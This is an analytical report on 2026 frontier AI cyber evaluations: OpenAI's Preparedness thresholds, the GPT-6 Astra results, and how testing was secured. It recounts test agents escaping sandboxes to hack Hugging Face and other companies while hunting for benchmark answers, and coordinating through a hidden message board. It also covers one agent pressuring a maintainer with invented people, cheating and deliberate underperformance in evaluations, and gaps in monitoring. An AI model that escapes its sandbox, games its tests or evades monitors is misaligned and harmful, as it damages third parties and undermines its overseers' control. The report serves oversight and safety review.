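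More exact definitions would help, but they go out of date. What counts as strong protection changes as defenders adopt new tools, and an ability that looks advanced today may soon be routine. A sensible compromise is for the company to keep the general definition and, before each round of tests, write down which systems count as hardened, how many successes count as "many", and how much human help is allowed. The company could keep the names of the systems confidential and give the document to an outside evaluator, who could later confirm that nobody had changed it.

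On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not "rule out" Critical capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. This wording is useful because a test shows only what a model did with the effort the testers made, and better tools or more attempts might bring out more. A developer that waited for proof could spend weeks handling a Critical model under weaker protections. OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding, and the stricter controls were in place from the start of that period.

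A safety buffer would serve the same purpose more predictably. It is a margin below the threshold within which the developer treats the model as if it had already crossed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 framework, objected that OpenAI treated its test results as a lower bound on ability but set no buffer. Anthropic previously had a sixfold buffer but dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to show how large the buffer should be.

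A "cannot rule out" standard doesn't require a number, but no rule specifies how much doubt is enough, so the company has a great deal of discretion. A developer that tests lightly will also find less to worry about. Reviewers should ask what evidence would have allowed the company to rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and whether its staff wrote that down before testing began.

### The missing response to Critical

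The same critique identified a more serious gap in OpenAI's framework, which defined the Critical threshold without working out what OpenAI would do when a model reached it. The critique also called the High threshold vague and the Critical threshold extremely high, and warned that AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it automated their work. The definition of High partly addresses that warning, because the word "including" makes automation an example and not a requirement, but OpenAI would have to choose to read it that way.

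The standard for safeguards was no firmer. Safeguards at High had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that this phrase would fit any dangerous capability at any level. However, the paper considered cyber misuse relatively low-stakes for models that a developer can withdraw, because people would probably notice small-scale misuse before anything larger happened. This reasoning doesn't cover an unreleased model that acts on its own, as the one that breached Hugging Face did.

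In August 2026 OpenAI had to fill the gap quickly. On 7 August it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. On 18 August it reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It restarted that run on 28 August, announced on 1 September that Astra was Critical, and released the model two days later.

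These were real sacrifices, and they show that OpenAI did not simply ignore its own threshold. They are weaker evidence that the framework worked as written, because it required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified a Critical standard, and some training and evaluation of Astra continued under the new controls. OpenAI could reply that the new controls were that standard, or that the rule did not apply until it had firmly found Astra to be Critical. The second reply would leave the rule with almost no effect, because OpenAI declared Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient in the same post.

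On either account, OpenAI set the standard after it had seen the results. The 1 September post was more specific than the framework. It required safeguards that robustly prevent malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, and that rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. But OpenAI still summed up its judgement in the phrase "sufficiently minimize", and it did not state how often a safeguard could fail and still be sufficient. The post therefore only partly answered the 2025 criticism. It is also hard to know how much the threshold achieved by itself, because OpenAI linked the two-week training pause to the Hugging Face breach.

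OpenAI promised on 18 August to "evolve" the framework. Axios reported that the company was rewriting it and that most of the document dated from 2023. No rewritten version appears to have come out by early December. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) shows that OpenAI released Astra under the existing framework, and OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new framework among its posts between 7 October and 9 November.

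OpenAI later published two related pieces, neither of which is the promised rewrite. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) describes safeguards at each stage from research to release, and *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November) proposes safety standards that developers could share.

The delay matters because Critical is the framework's highest level, and Astra has already reached it. A far more dangerous successor would get the same label, and no higher threshold would require OpenAI to do more. The company needs to define the next level and its protections before it tests a model that might reach it.

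## Securing the test environment and internal use of the model

Testers check whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold by asking it to break into computers, usually with some of its safeguards switched off. If the model escapes the test environment, it may attack real systems before the developer knows how capable it is. Reviewers therefore have to approve the test environment before the first dangerous test.

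Cyber tests are also unusually likely to make a model act outside its permitted limits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that these tests favour persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles, and that developers run them many thousands of times. A fault that appears in one run in 10,000 will probably appear at least once in 20,000 runs.

The main protection is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what a model's code can reach. In the summer of 2026, several developers learned that their sandboxes, or those of their outside testers, were weaker than they had thought.

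### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar scale that it never intended to release. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find software flaws and build working exploits. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left off the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its products.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the tasks before the incident. Agents looking for the answers got onto the internet through a shared internal service, guessed that Hugging Face might host the solutions, and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave messages for one another, and 93% of the tasks they discussed in those messages were among the 198.

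Much of this effort did not help the agents cheat. Most of them already had the answer they needed, but they believed the grading software would also check how they had found it. Some kept attacking Hugging Face for days, which did not improve their scores because OpenAI's version of the software made no such check.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. The agents also used accounts on four other services and gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

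Hugging Face noticed the attack first, through a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company shut the intruder out, told the police and published its account on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July, an alert notified OpenAI of suspicious activity on its own systems, and the next day its staff linked that activity to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July, writing that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true, but Hugging Face had already stopped the attack on its own systems.

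### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the tests. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert that responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded and disabled the shared service, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

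OpenAI admits that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. It has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run. This suggests that the old rules were unclear on both points, a problem that a stronger sandbox would not have fixed.

OpenAI also had software that checks a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, for signs of misbehaviour. It used this software on most of its employees' work with coding agents and on many training runs, but not on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had used the incident to make its monitors better at spotting such behaviour, so a new kind of incident would be a harder test.

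In another experiment after the incident, OpenAI found that running models with the instructions and supporting software of its consumer products could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. Testers who need to remove a model's refusals can still tell it which systems it may attack.

### Similar incidents at other companies

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The runs involved a test environment belonging to Irregular, an outside testing company. A configuration error had left the environment connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. In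 the most serious case, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A random check of 1% of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of them. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had generally waited until tests were over to review transcripts, and had then reviewed only a sample.

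Anthropic at first called these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later it also blamed two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. The later view is more convincing, because a configuration error explains how the models reached real systems but not why Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking one after recognising that it was real. A newer research model stopped at that point, though Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from so few cases.

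Irregular's tests led to break-ins by other developers' models too. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target. Meta's model exploited a flaw in another company's service, which Meta blamed on a configuration error by Irregular, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported that Google's Gemini broke into three companies. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, dates those breaches to May and adds that Gemini reportedly retrieved no information.

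*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular described the breaches at all four developers as a single issue and told the companies about it in late July. The public did not learn of Google's case until September. A testing company's mistake can affect all the developers that use it, so they have good reason to tell one another quickly when something goes wrong.

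The UK's AISI deliberately gave models internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, with 17 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

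AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring because the test had no monitoring of its own. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI published its new research-security measures in August 2026. Some were already in force, while others were still being built.

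| Measure | What it involves | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated workloads | Untrusted code, including code that a model writes, runs in stronger sandboxes | A model that takes over its test machine cannot easily reach others |
| Restricted networks | Two independent layers of network controls; high-risk work gets no internet access except through a controlled service | One compromised service does not open a way out |
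| Fewer standing privileges | Fewer permanent access rights, and no vulnerable shared services | A stolen login gives access to less |
| Monitoring of tool use | Monitors cover tests and reinforcement learning with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and all use of tools by Astra | Staff learn of dangerous behaviour while it is happening |
| 30-minute rule | Staff pause an activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false | Doubt leads to a pause |
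| Alignment evaluations | OpenAI tests behaviour throughout a model's life, even if only its own staff will use the model | Staff can find a model that exceeds its instructions before they rely on it |

The new network controls address the main technical weakness in July, when the test machines had no direct internet connection but could reach a service that did. OpenAI designed the controls on the assumption that a model may defeat any one of them.

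The monitoring uses small detectors to inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and its whole sequence of actions, because steps that look harmless separately can add up to an attack. In October 2026, METR, an independent evaluation group, reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood in July, before OpenAI extended it to the tests and training runs listed in the table.

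The 30-minute rule would probably have changed the decision on 27 June, when staff let a run continue because they saw no need to stop it. But a dangerous run could still continue for an hour, because OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors finding a problem, and staff then have another 30 minutes to decide. That is slow compared with the models. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events in an attack that lasted about three days, an average of over 200 an hour. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

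Anthropic's new classifier acts sooner, blocking the action, ending the task and alerting a person when it detects an attempt to escape a test environment. This is safer against a fast model, but the classifier can block only what it recognises, and a false alarm interrupts a legitimate test. During training, a model that loses rewards whenever a monitor catches it may learn to hide its behaviour, so Anthropic modified the version it uses in training to avoid encouraging this.

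OpenAI's plan for alignment evaluations is the least definite of the measures. OpenAI has promised to test models that it uses only internally and to set thresholds for intervening during training, but its August plan does not require a model to pass before staff can use it. A team that wants to start work can therefore treat a bad result as a problem to fix later.

An experiment at Anthropic shows why such a block could matter. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments where it could cheat. In simulated tests, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. Flaws in training can therefore cause dangerous behavior, which an evaluation could catch before the model is used internally.

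### What the changes cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring a task adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the model, though the figure varies a good deal between tasks. OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning added to the burden, and on 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to safer systems.

Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In a separate effort that began in April, it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. A company facing such delays and staffing demands is tempted to monitor only the activities it considers most dangerous. OpenAI did this before July and left out the tests that led to the breach. Monitoring those tests would have been much less disruptive than what followed, which included shutting down the research model and pausing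 training.

Tighter security can also make the tests less informative. A model without internet access may do worse than a real attacker who has it, and a pause in outside testing delays evidence that the developer needs before release. AISI still wants realistic tests, but its staff must now justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default.

### Internal use before announcement

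Developers often use a new model internally well before announcing it. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026.

Everyday internal use can expose faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to an unreleased model after it showed unwanted behaviour that the company's evaluations had not captured, then restored limited access with new safeguards. Passing an evaluation is therefore not enough to justify giving the whole company access at once. It is safer to start with a small, closely monitored group of users.

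Employees give AI agents access to source code, credentials and company systems so that the agents can do useful work. This is dangerous if the model can break into computers, because it already has access inside the company.

Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences in early April. It had concluded that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that traditional access controls and monitoring were no longer adequate for internal use of agents. Most teams met the effort's targets by early summer. Anthropic had some protections before the effort began, including isolated sandboxes for training and tests, but by then its staff had probably been using the model for weeks.

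Outsiders have little chance to check the period between a model's first internal use and its announcement. The state laws normally require a confidential summary of internal risk every three months, so a developer could use a model internally for six weeks and announce it before the next summary was due.

Securing internal use of a model also does not secure the tests run on it. Anthropic wrote that its work on internal agents had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. OpenAI had likewise focused on its employees' coding agents and its most advanced training runs. Both companies monitored the model more closely when it was helping staff write software than when they were testing its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

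### What to ask for before testing begins

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices, which it also applies to itself. Those practices and the failures of summer 2026 suggest what a reviewer should ask to see:

1. Written approval for each safeguard that testers will switch off, with the name of the person who gave it. Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, raised the question of who authorises such reductions in a letter to Meta after its incident.
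2. A check, made just before the tests, that the sandbox has no internet connection except to the model itself. Outside testers should provide the same proof. If a test needs wider access, the reviewer should see the reason and how staff will detect and stop a model that goes out of bounds.
3. The results of a supervised trial in which the model itself looked for weaknesses in the sandbox, without internet access and with orders to stop and report if it succeeded.
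4. Evidence that each task has a solution the model can reach by the intended route.
5. The exact instructions that the model will receive, including which targets and actions are off limits. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone misconfigures the network. "You do not have internet access" becomes false, and may lead the model to treat real systems as part of the exercise.
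6. A timed drill of the monitoring, from a staged alert to a stopped run. It should include a weekend, because the intruder spread through Hugging Face's systems over one.
7. A record of earlier warnings from the same model or test environment, including who decided that testing could continue and why.
8. A plan for telling outside organisations if the model reaches their systems. Anthropic had still not reached one of the three affected organisations when it published its findings.
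9. For internal use, the results of the alignment evaluation, a list of who will get access first, and the findings that would make the developer withdraw it.

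## Measuring what the model can do in cybersecurity

In a capability review, testers find out what a model could do for a determined attacker, before anyone considers how well the safeguards would stop that attacker. Testers start with cheap tests and move to more expensive ones. They first run automated benchmarks, then try problems that the model cannot have seen in training. Next, security experts have the model work on real software in a laboratory, and outside organisations run their own tests. The developer then compares the results with its threshold.

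GPT-6 Astra is a useful example because OpenAI published something about each of these steps. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mostly compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why a score is a lower bound

Breaking into a test system shows that a model has the ability to do so, but a failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it too little time, poor tools or only one attempt. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. They can't try everything, so a valid score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

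Testers usually limit how many tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) a model may use on a task, and the size of this budget makes a large difference to the results. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's short cyber tasks only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens. No model completed one of its simulated company networks with a budget below 30 million.

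AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the testing company Irregular, found that success rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. On that pattern, the model would succeed about 17.5% of the time with 10 million. A developer with a 25% threshold would therefore clear the model after testing it with 2 million or 10 million tokens, but not with 50 million.

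Cost is a weak reason to test a model with a small token budget. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most, although the total grows quickly when testers need many tasks and several repeats of each. Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. For example, if ten attempts cost $20 each and two succeed, the cost per success is $100. A reviewer can compare that figure with what a criminal would pay a skilled person to do the same job.

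A model's performance also depends on its harness, the software that lets it run commands and keep track of its work. In a ranking by the consultancy Booz Allen, Claude Mythos was the only one of 18 models to break all the way into a live network. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness then closed the gap. A reviewer who had seen only the first ranking would have thought the other models much safer than they were.

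Refusals can also look like inability. If a model refuses 30 of 100 tasks and solves 35 of the other 70, it scores 35% when refusals count as failures and 50% when testers leave them out. The 50% figure may be wrong too, because the refused tasks are unlikely to be typical. It is better to stop the model from refusing before testing, as OpenAI does. AISI tests with developers' cyber classifiers switched off for the same reason. A model may also underperform on purpose, for example if it works out that a high score would bring restrictions. AISI has evaluated ten methods of detecting this.

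A score can also be too high because the model memorized the answer, cheated, or benefited from a grading error. Testers can therefore treat a score as a lower bound only after checking for all three.

### Automated benchmarks

ExploitBench, one of the public benchmarks OpenAI used, contains 41 known flaws in the part of a browser that runs web pages' code. The model gets five attempts at each flaw and earns credit for up to 16 stages of progress towards full control. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

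The scoring rule is generous because one complete success in five attempts earns full marks. A model that succeeds in half of its attempts would earn full marks about 97% of the time. The rule is a sensible way to measure exploit development, since an attacker can keep trying in private until something works, but it does not show how reliable the model is.

A perfect score also means that the benchmark is saturated, with the best models so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish them. For this reason, OpenAI had already retired two older tests that it had used to judge whether models reached High. A saturated test still shows that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but not how much more the model could do.

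ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI's models were taking when they broke into Hugging Face, is not yet saturated. GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra tuned for security work, scored 48.5% on it in November, against 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to OpenAI figures in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

Test designers have responded to saturation by making the tasks longer. Irregular wrote in *A Frontier Fortnight* that tests built around a single flaw had been standard a year earlier but were no longer enough. The company now also uses scenarios that require a model to plan and carry out a whole operation.

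Grading errors can make a score too low or too high. SEC-bench Pro tests whether a model can find 183 flaws in browser software, but its public grading program could not always identify which flaw the model had triggered, which capped scores. OpenAI added a second AI agent to check the cause and told the benchmark's maintainer about the problem. ExploitGym guards against inflated scores by requiring an AI judge to confirm that the model used the intended flaw rather than a shortcut.

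Because grading has improved, new scores are not comparable with those in older system cards. OpenAI also changed its ExploitBench scoring, which raised results slightly. Anyone measuring progress between two models should use scores from the same round of testing.

Models try to cheat often enough that testers have to check for it every time. Every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests, for example by searching the internet for solutions or probing the evaluation software for the answer. The Decoder reports that the rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates count attempts, whether or not they worked, and are probably too low because AISI used an automated monitor that can miss some attempts.

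AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* says that staff review transcripts by hand and that, as far as they know, no successful cheating has inflated a result the institute published. Asking a model whether it cheated is no substitute for this review, because models did not reliably admit to what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

### Fresh problems that avoid contamination

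The flaws in ExploitBench are public, so a model's training data may include explanations of how to exploit them. OpenAI thought this contamination might have inflated Astra's perfect score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw in the same software and used that instead. Recalling published flaws is useful to an attacker whose target has not installed updates, but it is a much weaker sign that a model can handle a flaw nobody has written about, as a threshold based on zero-days requires.

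OpenAI therefore built a second set of 20 serious flaws in the same software, all disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra took full control far more often than Sol while using far fewer tokens, so memory alone cannot explain its lead. It also found and used two zero-days that OpenAI had not known about. With only 20 flaws, though, each one accounts for five percentage points of the score. Such a set also goes out of date quickly, because explanations of the flaws will probably be in the next model's training data.

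Tests built from private material stay useful for longer. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how a program behaves without seeing its source code, using unpublished programs written by the benchmark's designers. Given four attempts at each task, Astra solved 99.2% and Sol 68.7%, so the benchmark was already close to saturated when OpenAI first included it in a system card. Its 262 tasks come from only 19 programs, so they provide much less independent evidence than 262 unrelated tasks would.

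Testers can avoid published answers by using flaws that are still secret. OpenAI did this in Sandbox Bench, where all but one of the flaws are zero-days. Astra succeeded against 10 of the 22 targets and Sol against one. The targets resemble software that OpenAI uses to run untrusted code and control network connections, so the result is also evidence of how safely the company can test its next model. OpenAI says it surrounds this software with further layers of isolation.

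### Expert-supervised trials on real software

Benchmark tasks show the model where to look, or at least guarantee that there is something to find, but someone attacking a real product has no such guarantee. OpenAI's security experts therefore gave Astra widely used, hardened software and asked it to find unknown flaws and exploit them.

The experts watched for danger and checked the results, but they were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. This rule matters because a human partner normally helps a great deal by pointing the model towards promising areas and stopping it from wasting days on dead ends. Astra had web access, the products' source code, ordinary research tools and up to 64 subagents (other AI agents working under its direction). This is strong elicitation, and more than some attackers would have, since many companies keep their source code private.

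In the browser trial, Astra produced its first working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. In the operating-system trial, Astra went from an ordinary user's access to full control within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers and withheld the product names because some systems may still be unpatched.

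These are the most important results in the system card, and also the hardest to interpret. OpenAI writes that its experts supervised "several" evaluations on targets "including" a browser and an operating system, but it describes only these two. Two successes out of two targets would suggest a much more capable model than two out of ten. A system card would be far more informative if it gave the number of targets and attempts, which it could do without naming any product.

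### What Irregular found

Irregular ran three sets of tests on Astra in sandboxes without public internet access. A misconfigured Irregular test environment had contributed to the summer's break-ins. FrontierCyber gives a model a goal and real, current software and hardware in which no flaw has been planted. CyScenarioBench contains long, multi-stage operations. The Atomic Challenges are short tasks that each test one skill. The table combines figures from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* and OpenAI's system card.

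| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| **FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges** | 86 solved (38%) | 34 solved (15%) |
| Easy | 63% | 14% |
| Medium | 30% | 15% |
| Hard | 39% | 17% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | None | None |
| **CyScenarioBench, average success** | 59% | 27% |
| Solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| **Atomic, network attack** | 100% | 94% |
| **Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws** | 100% | 85% |
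| **Atomic, evading detection** | 52% | 51% |

The difficulty labels are Irregular's predictions, and the models' results did not match them closely. Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol's success rate rose slightly with each step from Easy to Hard. Challenges that human experts expect to be difficult are evidently not always difficult for a model, so a developer should be careful about basing a threshold on such labels.

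The model's failures on the Elite challenges are weaker evidence of a limit on its ability than they seem, because a model that would solve 20% of such challenges would still have about a one in five chance of failing all seven.

Models seem more likely to be limited in evasion, the one skill in the table that hardly changed. Evasion matters a great deal against an organisation that monitors its network, because a model may find a way in and still trigger an alarm. Most cyber tests don't measure evasion because nobody is monitoring the target.

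Irregular observed no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets, a term its report does not define. In one successful browser attack, the test setup disabled a protection that ordinary users have, so the attack would have needed another step to work against them. Irregular still concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. Astra's successful runs also cost about a third as much as Sol's, assuming the same price per token, so an attacker could afford to try more often.

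### What the UK AI Security Institute found

AISI uses two main kinds of cyber test. In the first, models attempt 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. Each task tests a skill such as finding a flaw or breaking weak encryption. The second uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to link many steps into a complete attack.

On expert-level short tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI had earlier reported 73% for Mythos Preview. The two figures for Mythos Preview differ by 4.4 points, more than the 2.8-point gap between the models, so these results do not show that GPT-5.5 was the stronger model.

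The short tasks are also becoming too easy. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. AISI had limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task, a deliberately low limit that allows comparison between new and old models. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate how long a task they can handle. Such a test is good for tracking a trend, but a developer deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold needs to use a much higher token limit.

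AISI's first widely reported range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. GPT-5.5 later completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts.

Three is more than two, but ten runs are too few to rank the models. A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of underlying success rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. If *p* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of runs and *z* is 1.96, the interval is:

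(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 3 successes in 10, this comes to 0.36 ± 0.25, or about 11–60%. For 2 in 10, it is about 6–51%, so the intervals overlap almost completely. The table gives the same calculation for later results.

| Range | Model | Completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The Last Ones** | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
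| | GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 6–51% |
| | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| | GPT-5.5, May report | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| **Cooling Tower** | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| **Zero Energy** | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

Even the May results, 6 against 3, do not show which model was better. If the two models were equally able, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. A real difference is still possible, even though the intervals overlap, but AISI would need roughly 290 runs of each model to distinguish true success rates of 30% and 20% with reasonable confidence. By contrast, Astra's 10 of 22 on Sandbox Bench (27–65%) is clearly better than Sol's 1 of 22 (1–22%), despite the small numbers.

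A release review rarely needs to rank models. If the threshold is whether a model can complete such an attack without help, one genuine success is enough to meet it, and both models had more than one.

Developers need to test again close to release because a model's capabilities can change between checkpoints. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested never completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, but a newer checkpoint completed it three times.

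Both ranges were easier to attack because they had no active defenders and did not penalize a model for setting off alerts. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had gained access to them.

AISI built Zero Energy to be much harder. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, follows many of the usual best practices, and has no deliberately planted way in. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

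The range had taken five months to design, build and secure. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that one run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The medians are a better guide to what an attacker could expect. They were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives several reasons for caution. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. AISI turned off one set of Windows protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was smaller and tidier than most real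 ones and, unlike most, used no cloud services. It is therefore hard to say whether a real company would be easier or harder to attack.

Other limits suggest that the result understates the danger. AISI noted that a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' performance. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, although that is the kind of misuse most companies' lower thresholds describe.

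### Whether Astra meets the Critical threshold

The system card does not specify which of the two Critical conditions Astra met. One is exploiting zero-days in many hardened systems. The other is carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's 1 September announcement described the finding in words close to the first condition.

Astra arguably meets the first condition, because it found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks without expert advice. Irregular independently saw it find and exploit zero-days in other widely used products. Testing on Sandbox Bench produced several more, although OpenAI does not describe those targets as hardened.

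The case against this is that two hardened products may not count as "many", and that Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets. In the browser trial, Astra first succeeded against a weakened copy, and it reached the official version only after people noticed the problem and gave it a new instruction. A strict reading would count that as human intervention, but this objection is weaker than the one about numbers because the instruction corrected the test rather than helping with the attack.

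Irregular's finding and OpenAI's may both be correct, because the two may have meant different things by "hardened", and OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access, which Irregular did not. When two tests give different results about what a model can do, a verified success is stronger evidence than a failure, because the failure may be due to weaker elicitation. But outsiders cannot verify the success OpenAI reported, since it withheld the products' names and the details.

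OpenAI therefore had good evidence on 1 September that Astra could defeat some hardened systems, but much less evidence that it could defeat many. OpenAI was still right to treat the model as Critical, because Astra had broken into each of the two products in less than two days of work, and there was no reason to think OpenAI had happened to choose the only two that Astra could break into.

The evidence for the second condition was weaker at that point. Taking over one browser is not a complete attack on an organisation, and Irregular's scenarios tested complete operations but did not show that the targets were hardened. Zero Energy matches the condition's wording much more closely. The models received only a goal, and AISI reported that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. Constantin reports that AISI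 thought the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

On balance, Zero Energy makes the second condition the better supported of the two, mainly because an outside body designed and ran the test. The Astra models succeeded in all 23 completed runs, which is unlikely to be luck. The test had limitations. Nobody was monitoring the network, so it was not a hardened target, and an attack helped by a configuration error does not show what the model could do from the intended starting point. However, these limitations do not explain why Sol failed every time on the same range.

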